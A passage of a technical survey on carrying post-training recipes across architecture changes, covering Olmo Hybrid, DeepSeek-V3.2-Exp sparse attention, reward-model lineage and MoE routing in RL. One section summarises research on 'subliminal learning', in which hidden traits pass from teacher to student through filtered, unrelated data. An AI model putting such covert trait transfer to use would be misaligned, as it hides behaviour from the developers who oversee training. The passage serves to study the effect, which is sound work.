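| IFBench | 30.0 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | +4.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 | +13.0 |

The hybrid keeps its pretraining lead in knowledge through every stage, but most of its shortfall in reasoning appears at the last stage, DPO. With the same preference pairs, DPO raised Olmo 3 by 16.8 points on AIME 2024 and the hybrid by only 3.4. The gains were 14.5 and 6.2 on MATH, and 18.3 and 10.0 on BBH. On AlpacaEval, however, the hybrid gained 30.7 points and Olmo 3 only 21.5, so DPO was not simply less effective on the hybrid.

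An AIME competition has only 30 problems, so 13.4 points amount to about four of them. MATH and BBH are much larger tests and show a difference in the same direction, so bad luck in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. Bad luck in training is harder to rule out, since the comparison includes only one hybrid and one Olmo 3.

On IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval, the tests closest to alignment, the hybrid did about as well as Olmo 3 or better. These results are mildly encouraging for instruction following but give little evidence about refusals, which Merrill and colleagues left for future work. The 13-point gap on AlpacaEval also calls for caution, because a recipe can greatly change how a model answers people even when its developers keep the preference data the same.

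### What else differed

Recurrent layers are not all that separates the two models. Merrill and colleagues and Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* list these differences:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Attention heads and layer width | 32 and 4,096 | 30 and 3,840 |
| Tokens in the first phase of pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 5.50 trillion |
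| Pretraining data | The original 7B mixture | The improved mixture from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning rate schedule | Piecewise | Smooth (cosine) decay to a tenth of the maximum |
| Middle phase of pretraining | The original 7B mixture | More heavily filtered data, twice the batch size, two runs merged into one model |
| Method for long texts | YaRN | DroPE |
| Think SFT data | Original | Function-calling examples added |

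A recurrent layer of this type needs more weights than the attention layer it replaces, and a hybrid with all 32 heads would have had 7.7 billion weights. To keep the size difference small, Ai2 removed two heads, which also brought the hybrid's training speed close to Olmo 3's. The change of data mixture also looks fairly harmless, since preliminary runs with the old mixture showed similar trends early in training.

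The method for long texts matters more. Olmo 3 marks each token's position by rotating its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. YaRN stretches these rotations so that they cover longer texts, while DroPE removes them altogether and trains the model to manage without. On RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, Olmo 3 scores 70.9 at 64,000 tokens and the released hybrid scores 85.0. But Ai2 also made a hybrid with YaRN, and it scores 76.9. So 8.1 of the 14.1 points come from DroPE, and at most 6 from the recurrent layers. Without that extra model, one would have credited the architecture with the whole improvement. Merrill and colleagues note that the different long-text recipe may have affected post-training as well. (They give its length as 100 billion tokens, the model card as 50 billion.)

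The post-training settings may differ too. The hybrid's two SFT stages used a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of the 8 × 10⁻⁵ that *WildTrace* reports for SFT on Olmo 3. The DPO settings match in the two accounts.

The comparison is also uneven in a less visible way, because Ai2 developed the recipe on Olmo 3. Its engineers chose data and settings while watching that model's scores, then applied most of the recipe unchanged to the hybrid. Readers therefore can't tell from the table of scores how much of a gap comes from the architecture, the recipe or a poor match between the two. The table also doesn't show how either model would perform after the full recipe, because Olmo 3's finished versions go through RL, while the released hybrid versions stop at SFT or DPO.

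### Why the hybrid needed special decoding settings

Olmo Hybrid's scores also depend on the software that generates its answers. Merrill and colleagues used vLLM, a program for running language models, and had to turn off two of its optimisations. One is cascade attention, which saves work when several prompts begin with the same text, and the other is compilation, which turns the model's operations into faster code. They warn that scores drop steeply if either is left on. But they got similar scores with compilation on when they stored the recurrent state as 32-bit numbers, which suggests that repeated rounding to lower precision is part of the problem.

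Rounding does more harm in a recurrent layer because of how the layer stores the past. An attention layer computes a token's key and value once, rounds them and leaves them alone, so an error in one entry stays in that entry. A Gated DeltaNet layer rewrites its whole matrix $S$ at every token, starting from a version that already contains rounding errors. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the new error at token $t$, the accumulated error $E_t$ follows the same rule as the state itself:

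$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \varepsilon_t$$

The key has length one and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket can never make an old error larger. Only $\alpha_t$ reliably makes it smaller, and a layer that is meant to remember things for a long time keeps $\alpha_t$ close to 1. With $\alpha_t$ fixed at 0.999, errors that all point the same way can add up to

$$\frac{1}{1-0.999} = 1000$$

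times the error of a single step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1 again, and after a hundred such additions the stored value is still 1 when it should be 1.3. A distortion like this only has to tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens once, since the model then continues from the token it wrote.

Leftover rounding errors may explain part of the hybrid's losses on AIME and BBH, and Merrill and colleagues expect that better software could narrow the gap. But such errors should hurt most in the longest answers, which presumably come from the Think SFT checkpoint, trained on reasoning up to 32,000 tokens long. At that checkpoint, the hybrid trails by only 3.4 points on AIME 2024. After DPO, when the model no longer thinks at length before it answers, the gap is about four times as large.

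The same problem could easily spoil a safety comparison. If a tester ran a hybrid with vLLM's default settings and found that it refused fewer harmful requests than a transformer, the cause might be the software. Before drawing conclusions about refusals, the tester can check whether the hybrid's capability scores match the published ones.

### Whether a different student needs different teachers

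Interconnects' best guess about what went wrong is that Olmo Hybrid is different enough from Olmo 3 that data chosen for Olmo 3 don't suit it. Much of the data in the early stages consists of answers written by stronger models, the teachers, so training on them is a form of distillation. The model with the best scores is often not the best teacher, and different students may need different teachers. If so, the remedy would be to replace the answers while keeping the prompts and the algorithms.

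There is good evidence that the hybrid base model differs from the transformer. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave both models the same texts and compared the probability each assigned to every next token. The hybrid's probability was about 4 percent higher on average for nouns, verbs and other content words, and about 2 percent higher for function words such as "of". This advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In constructed examples, the hybrid was better at keeping track of which person had which role, and the transformer was better at predicting the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening bracket.

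These differences are systematic, but they are small and mostly favour the hybrid. Li and Merrill also measured ordinary prose, code and markup rather than the teachers' answers. Their method would work just as well on those answers, and Ai2 has released both models and the post-training data. This would show whether the answers are less natural for the hybrid than for Olmo 3, though a teacher whose answers are natural for the student does not necessarily improve it most.

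The stage-by-stage scores only partly support the teacher hypothesis. If the SFT answers suited the hybrid badly, it should have fallen behind during SFT. After Think SFT, it trails by two to three points on the harder mathematics tests. After Instruct SFT, it is level or slightly ahead in mathematics and 3.7 points behind on BBH. The hypothesis could still hold, since both models score below 10 on AIME after Instruct SFT, too low to reveal much, and DPO may have exposed a weakness acquired earlier. The MATH scores are harder to reconcile with it, because the hybrid was 1.6 points ahead just before DPO and 6.7 behind just after.

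That pattern is a reason to examine the preference pairs. The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the probabilities of the two responses, not on how likely the model was to write either of them before training. Suppose that Model A initially gives each of two short responses a probability of 10 percent, and Model B gives each 0.01 percent. In both models, training multiplies the probability of the preferred response by 1.65 and that of the rejected one by 0.61. With $\beta$ at 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.007 for both models.

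| | Model A: preferred | Model A: rejected | Model B: preferred | Model B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| After DPO | 16.5% | 6.1% | 0.0165% | 0.0061% |

Model A now behaves differently on this prompt. Model B has reached the same loss, but more than 99.9 percent of its answers are outside the preference pair, and whether those answers improve depends on how the weight changes generalise. Preference pairs are therefore most informative when they resemble what the model would write anyway, so pairs that work well for Olmo 3 may work less well for the hybrid.

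This explanation fits the timing better than the teacher hypothesis, but it assumes that the pairs are closer to Olmo 3's writing than to the hybrid's. That would follow if Olmo 3 wrote some of the responses. If other models wrote both responses in every pair, the data were off-policy for both Olmo models, and the difference in fit might be slight. The hybrid's AlpacaEval score also rose by 30.7 points, which is unlikely if the pairs barely changed its behaviour. Perhaps the hybrid learned the style of the pairs more easily than the careful reasoning in them.

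Answer length is another possible explanation. A model that writes out fewer steps usually does worse on competition mathematics, and DPO can change how much a model writes. Merrill and colleagues' comparison of the stages includes scores but not answer lengths.

Two experiments would distinguish most of these possibilities. Ai2 could sample new pairs from the hybrid itself and repeat only the DPO stage. If the MATH and AIME scores recovered, the old pairs caused the drop. Ai2 could also train both models on answers from several teachers and check whether each does best with a different teacher. A second transformer pretrained from a new random start would be a useful control, because it might also do best with a different teacher.

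### DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, where the scores hardly moved

DeepSeek changed less. Its V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, is V3.1-Terminus with sparse attention: for each token, the model looks back at only a selection of the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025) describes a small additional component, called the lightning indexer, which gives every earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

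$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are the indexer's own small query and key vectors, $w_{t,j}$ sets the weight of each indexer head, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. If the text is shorter than that, the main attention uses every token, exactly as before.

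DeepSeek added the indexer in two steps, starting from the V3.1-Terminus base checkpoint and using the same kind of data that had earlier taught that model to handle long texts. In the first step it froze the whole model except the indexer and trained the indexer to imitate the existing attention. If $p_t$ is the share of attention that the old mechanism gives to each earlier token, the indexer minimises

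$$\sum_t D_{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{Softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

which is zero when its scores, turned into shares, match $p_t$ exactly. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the second step DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens at a low learning rate. The main model learned from ordinary next-token prediction, and the indexer kept learning to imitate the attention.

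For post-training, DeepSeek kept the pipeline, algorithm and data of V3.1-Terminus to measure the effect of sparse attention. The pipeline first uses RL to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. These models generate training data for the final model. The final model then goes through a single RL stage with GRPO that combines reasoning, tool use and human preferences.

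| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| SWE Verified (repairing software) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

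On the tests that DeepSeek scored in percent, V3.2-Exp's largest loss relative to V3.1-Terminus was 2.5 points, on HMMT, and its largest gain was 2.9 points, on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* attributes the losses on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT to shorter reasoning, and reports that they disappear in intermediate checkpoints whose outputs are about as long as V3.1-Terminus's. The two models' scores on BrowseComp and SWE Verified also improved at nearly the same pace during RL.

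*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the later report on the successor model, compares the two models' ratings from ChatbotArena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. On 10 November 2025 the ratings of V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp were close. This is the closest evidence on alignment in this case, but it is weak evidence on safety, since users can like two models equally even when the models differ in what they refuse.

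In November 2025, DeepSeek disclosed on the model's download page that its demonstration code also had a bug. The code arranged position information in the indexer incorrectly, which could make the model perform worse. Anyone who had tested the model with that code might have blamed sparse attention for any drop in performance.

### Why one recipe transferred better than the other

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that DeepSeek reused its earlier pretraining. V3.2-Exp started from the trained weights of V3.1-Terminus, so when post-training began, it still had most of what the old base model had learned, encoded in much the same way. Olmo Hybrid was pretrained from random weights, so post-training would have started from a new model even if the architecture had been an ordinary transformer.

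DeepSeek's change was also smaller than Ai2's. The indexer learned to pick the tokens to which the old attention already gave the most weight, and everything else in the layers stayed in place. Ai2 replaced the attention mechanism in three quarters of the layers with one that works differently.

The teachers also differed. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* describes the post-training data as the same, but also says that all the specialists started from the new base checkpoint. The prompts may have been identical, but the answers came from models with sparse attention and the same pretraining run as the student. In effect, the pipeline replaces the teachers whenever the base model changes. DeepSeek's result is therefore consistent with the teacher hypothesis but doesn't test it, because nobody trained V3.2-Exp on the old specialists' answers to see whether it would do worse.

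Finally, V3.2-Exp went through a long RL stage, in which the model learns from its own answers and can correct a poor start, whereas the Olmo comparison ends at DPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* reports that models trained on the specialists' data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and that RL removed the difference. A similar RL stage might have helped Olmo Hybrid.

The two cases differ in at least four ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Keeping the original pretraining run seems the strongest candidate, since it leaves the student nearly the same as before and so removes the reason for a mismatch. The cases suggest that re-running the recipe is a reasonable first attempt after a conversion that changes attention modestly. After a new pretraining run with different layers, it is safer for developers to expect some adjusting and to check scores after each stage to find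 which one causes trouble.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model is then trained on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, and names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

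In Cloud and colleagues' experiments this largely required the teacher and the student to share a base model. Their theory explains why, and a simplified version takes a few lines. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small and encodes the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training the student to match the teacher, with learning rate $\eta$, changes its weights by

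$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student thus moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from other weights, its own matrix $J'$ takes the place of the first $J^\top$ and the product can have either sign. This is the toy network's problem again. (The cat-loving teacher differs from the student by an instruction rather than by its weights. But such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, according to work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), and the student learns a similar vector.)

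Several later experiments support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between an Olmo model and a Qwen model in both directions for cats, dogs and tigers, and found none. For example, the Qwen student named the cat in 2.0 percent of answers before training on Olmo's numbers and 1.2 percent after. The condition also seems to hold for a skill, letter counting. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at this skill answered 11,000 general instructions. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 points in letter counting after training on those answers, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.8 percent before training.

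Other results suggest that a shared base model makes the transfer of hidden traits much stronger but is not strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that, in experiments with base models rather than chat models, transfer did not require the same random initialization, pretraining data, size or architecture, although it sometimes worked in only one direction. Some research also finds that hidden traits transfer between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

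Suppose a developer trains a model with a new architecture on SFT answers written by its aligned predecessor. If the new model is a conversion of the old one, or otherwise continues the same pretraining run, it may also inherit unintended tendencies that no reader would find in the text. These could be welcome, such as general caution, or unwelcome, such as a bias the developer had hoped to filter out. If the new model comes from a new pretraining run, it probably won't inherit most of these tendencies and will learn mainly what the data visibly contain. A desirable trait that has to survive the change therefore needs explicit examples and its own test. An unwanted trait is less likely to survive, but it still could, especially if the data are prose.

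DeepSeek's specialists and final model share a base checkpoint, so subliminal signals could in principle have passed between them. By contrast, Ai2 took much of its early data from other developers' models, which don't share a base with either Olmo 3 or the hybrid, so the loss of a subliminal signal is unlikely to have caused the hybrid's weaker reasoning.

It is uncertain how much of this matters in a real post-training run. The traits in these experiments are mostly favourite animals, and the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights, as developers often do in post-training. The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen student named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After it had learned to prefer wolves, it named them in 50.4 percent of answers when the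 prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, and in 12.9 percent without it.

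## Reward models and reinforcement learning on a changed architecture

A developer who changes the architecture can try to keep both the reward model and the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. Research shows that reward models don't always suit a new model, even one with the same architecture. For RL algorithms, researchers have closely studied the move from dense to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, where the standard method often fails. Most of this evidence concerns capability.

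### How a reward model steers training

Developers usually make a reward model out of an existing language model. They replace the output layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that returns a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$$

The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response $y_w$ higher relative to the rejected response $y_l$. If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, the model predicts that people would choose it $\sigma(2)$, or 88 percent, of the time.

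RL then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\right)$$

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving, much as in DPO. Without this penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. The best possible solution has a simple form:

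$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The same reward model can therefore produce different behaviour in two base models. Suppose a model can only refuse a harmful request or answer it, the reward model scores the refusal one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^5$, or about 148. If the old model initially refused 10 percent of the time, it ends at 94 percent. If the new model initially refused 0.1 percent of the time, it ends at 13 percent. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the example shows why a developer who keeps the reward model and $\beta$ still has to check how the new model behaves before training.

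A reward model can in principle score text from any architecture, but differences between tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can make this difficult in practice. If the reward model and the model being trained have different tokenizers, the training software has to turn each response back into text, split it again, and translate the special markers that separate conversation turns. This is mostly a nuisance when the reward model gives one score per response. The drift penalty has a stricter requirement because it compares probabilities token by token, so the frozen copy should be of the new model, not its aligned predecessor.

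A reward model learns from one collection of responses. If a new model writes differently, the reward model's scores could be unreliable even though the software runs without errors.

### When the reward model comes from another lineage

The best evidence on this comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a 1,865-prompt test of reward models. In most of its categories, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing would score 25 percent.

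Malik and colleagues checked whether high scores on the test lead to better language models by using 17 reward models to train the same starting model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. They also tried each reward model on an easier task, best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model writes 16 answers to each question and the reward model picks one, without any change to the weights. The table gives the ranges of scores, leaving out three deliberately bad reward models. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

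| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (nine models) | Tülu, alone or with Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three models) | Tülu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The starting model scored 54.1 on the PPO tests. All nine reward models in the top row raised it to about 60, although their RewardBench 2 scores differed by almost 19 points. The Llama-based reward models had the best RewardBench 2 scores but gave the smallest improvements. One of the deliberately bad reward models, with a RewardBench 2 score of 42.0, did as well in PPO (56.4) as the best Llama-based one. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker drift penalty.

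This is puzzling because the best-of-16 column shows that the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tülu's answers, so unfamiliarity with Tülu's writing can't be the whole problem. But best-of-16 only selects from answers that the starting model already writes, whereas PPO keeps changing the model to earn higher scores. Perhaps the Llama-based reward models judge Tülu's initial answers well but misjudge the answers that PPO moves towards. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the reward model's starting point and the model in training, but they do not test how the mismatch causes it.

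This experiment tests the effect of lineage, not architecture, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share an architecture, a tokenizer and a base model, and differ only in their post-training. The experiment excluded other tokenizers because they are complicated to support. If a difference in post-training alone can spoil a reward model, a developer can't assume that an old one will work on a new architecture. But the experiment doesn't show that a larger architecture change would do more harm. The sample is also small, with three Llama-based reward models and one starting model, and a single average over nine tests would hide any change in refusals.

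Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a good reward model instead of the reward model itself. When the architecture changes, that means keeping the preference pairs and training a new reward model from the new language model.

### Building the reward model again

A rebuilt reward model will not score responses exactly as the old one did, because its scores depend heavily on the model it is trained from. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion weights, using the same preference data but tuning the learning rate for each model. At the time, half of the top 30 entries on the original RewardBench were based on Llama 3 models. Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size raised the score by 3 to 14 percent, and models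 from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better.

A reward model's quality also depends on how much training its starting model has had. A reward model built from the Llama 3.1 base model scored 72.9 overall and 64.7 on the safety questions. One built from the SFT version of Tülu 3, which has the same base, scored 84.2 and 84.9. Starting from versions that had gone through later alignment stages lowered the overall score by 3 to 5 percent. Malik and colleagues also found that post-trained models make better reward models than base models do, though in their tests the later stages barely changed the average. A developer with a new base model should therefore probably run SFT first and build the reward model from the result.

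In the safety category of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to score one refusal above three responses that comply with a request that should be refused. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 89.6 percent of these right, while the best one from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 79.8 percent. On mathematics, the Qwen model did better, with 71.6 percent to Llama's 61.7. The ten-point safety gap, despite identical preference data, is direct evidence about alignment, but it measures the reward models rather than the behaviour of a model trained with them.

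Reward models also tend to favor responses from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had many reward models rank them. Reward models made from Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Tülu and Qwen. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models with the same training data. So training a new language model with an old reward model could shift its writing slightly towards the old family's style. The test doesn't show whether reward models also inherit moral or political leanings, because it compares whole responses without sorting them by the values they express.

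### Why a router upsets reinforcement learning

When a program assigns the reward by checking answers, there is no reward model to replace, but the RL algorithm may still fail on the new architecture. The best-documented case is the move from a dense to an MoE model, where the failure is caused by how RL algorithms reuse their samples.

Writing answers takes much of the time in RL. To save time, developers have the model write a large batch of answers, split it into several mini-batches and update the weights after each. By the second update, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. The algorithm corrects for this with the importance ratio, which compares the probability of each token under the two versions:

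$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the updated model is twice as likely to write a token as the sampling model was, the token is too rare in the batch and gets double weight. GRPO multiplies the ratio by the advantage $A$, which is positive for answers that score above their group's average and negative for those below it. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\left(w_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{low},\,1+\varepsilon_{high})\,A\right)$$

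Clipping replaces a ratio outside the allowed range, for example 0.8 to 1.27, with the nearest limit. A token whose ratio is clipped no longer affects the weights, which stops any one batch from moving the model too far.

A small update to a dense model changes the probabilities a little, but in an MoE model it can also change which experts process the token. For example, suppose a layer's router sends each token to whichever of two experts has the higher score. Expert 1 has a score of 2.001 and gives the next word a probability of 60 percent, while expert 2 has a score of 2.000 and gives it 15 percent. An update that raises expert 2's score by just 0.002 would switch the token to expert 2 and cut the probability from 60 to 15 percent.

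| What happens between sampling and training | Probability when sampling | Probability in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update, same expert | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| Router switches from expert 1 to expert 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Router switches from expert 2 to expert 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

A change of 0.002 in one router score is enough to cause the jump in the second row. The effect of a ratio of 4 depends on the answer's advantage, $A$. In a good answer, $A$ is positive, so clipping applies and the model learns nothing from the token. In a bad answer, $A$ is negative, so the minimum is the unclipped value and training lowers the token's probability with a gradient four times the normal size.

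The router can switch even when nobody has updated the weights. Developers typically generate answers with one program, such as SGLang, and compute the updates with another, such as Megatron. The two programs add numbers in different orders and so round them differently, and a router score of 2.001 in one may come out as 1.999 in the other. (Rounding also disturbs the recurrent layers of hybrids, through a different route.) Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two effects. With $\mu_{old}$ for the probability according to the program that wrote the answer, the full ratio is

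$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{old}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{old}}{\mu_{old}}}_{\text{different software}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{old}}}_{\text{different weights}}$$

GRPO in its original form corrects only for the second factor.

Zheng and colleagues also explain why large jumps do so much harm. The reward is for the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios. Token-level algorithms in effect replace this product with a sum, which is accurate only when every ratio is close to 1. For ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the product is 1.0302 and the approximation is $1+0.01+0.02=1.03$. For two ratios of 4, the product is 16 but the approximation is $1+3+3=7$.

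The toy layer exaggerates the effect, since a real layer combines several experts and is one of many, but the effect is still easy to measure. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then passed the same text through Megatron with the same weights. About 10 percent of the routers picked different experts, and for 94 percent of tokens the choice differed in at least one layer. The divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense Qwen model. Probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

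### Averaging the ratio over the whole answer

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces an algorithm known as GSPO. It gives every token in an answer the same ratio, the geometric mean of all $T$ token ratios:

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\right)^{1/T}$$

A token ratio of 4 and another of 0.25 now cancel out. If an answer of 4,000 tokens has one token ratio of 4 and the rest are 1, then $s$ is about 1.00035. Because the average moves so little, clipping has to be much tighter. The Qwen team allowed $s$ to fall by up to 0.0003 or rise by up to 0.0004, whereas in its GRPO runs it allowed token ratios to fall by up to 0.2 or rise by up to 0.27.

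The team compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from the Qwen3-30B-A3B base. GRPO converged normally only with an extra technique that holds the router's choices fixed, while GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher with the same amount of computation. Qwen then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO and with a variant that keeps the clipping but doesn't use the ratio as a weight. The two learning curves mostly overlap, which suggests that GSPO works mainly because it excludes whole answers whose probability has moved too far, rather than because of averaging. However, excluding an answer also discards whatever the model could have learned from its unaffected tokens. *HISPO* (2026) makes a related criticism, that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning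 as one unit.

### Replaying the router's choices

GSPO leaves the router free to switch and limits the consequences. Routing replay prevents the switch. In the version by Ma and colleagues, called R3, the software records which experts processed each token while the model was writing and forces the training program to use the same ones. If $I_i$ is 1 for the recorded experts and 0 for the others, and $z_i$ is the router's current score for expert $i$, that expert's share in the output is

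$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

The recorded choice is fixed, but the shares still depend on the current scores, so the router can keep learning. In the toy example, training would use expert 1 again and the ratio would stay near 1.

R3 halved the divergence between the two programs from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value, and slowed training by about 3 percent. The table shows results for a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight updates per batch. The score is the highest average across four mathematics tests during a run of up to 180 steps.

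| Method | Best score | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 | At step 120 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | No |
| GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | No |
| GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | No |

Replay (R3) made a large difference to GRPO but only a small one to GSPO. With a single update per batch, the weights have no time to change and only the software mismatch remains, yet GRPO still collapsed at step 60. R3 prevented the collapse and raised the best score from 62.2 to 71.8. It also helped in software repair, where GRPO without it collapsed after about 90 steps, and with a second MoE model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

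Zheng and colleagues found less benefit from R3 in a much larger set of experiments on a 30-billion-weight Qwen MoE model. With one update per batch, the most stable method was the basic RL algorithm with a correction for the software mismatch, and adding R3 brought no gain. Without that correction, training collapsed quickly whether or not they used R3. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay. An older form of replay, which records the experts that the training program picks before the first update, worked best at two updates, while R3 was better at four and eight.

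Their explanation is that replay improves the model as it behaves with the recorded experts, whereas users will get the model with whatever experts its router picks freely. When the ratios are already reliable, this distortion outweighs the benefit. To explain the disagreement over single updates, Zheng and colleagues point out that the runs by Ma and colleagues stopped at 180 steps and that their own setup was harsher, because it generated answers with 8-bit numbers. Neither point quite settles the disagreement. Ma and colleagues also tried a correction for the software mismatch, and their fine-tuned model still collapsed at step 105, although a run from the base model did not.

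### Reducing the weight of tokens whose routing has moved

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, reject replay altogether. They report that it restricted exploration and lowered performance, and that freezing the router made the model less adaptable. Their alternative lets the router change but reduces the influence of tokens for which it has changed a lot. For each token they look up the $K$ experts that the sampling model used in each of $L$ layers and compare the probability $p$ that the old and new routers give them:

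$$\gamma_t=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\log p_{new}^{(\ell,k)}-\log p_{old}^{(\ell,k)}\right|\right)$$

If nothing has changed, $\gamma_t$ is 1. If every expert's probability has halved, it is 0.5, and if the probabilities have halved in only a quarter of the layers, it is 0.84. The algorithm multiplies the clipped token ratio by $\gamma_t$ and then averages over the answer, much as GSPO does. A lower limit on $\gamma_t$ keeps tokens from losing their influence entirely. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a limit of 0.2 slowed learning.

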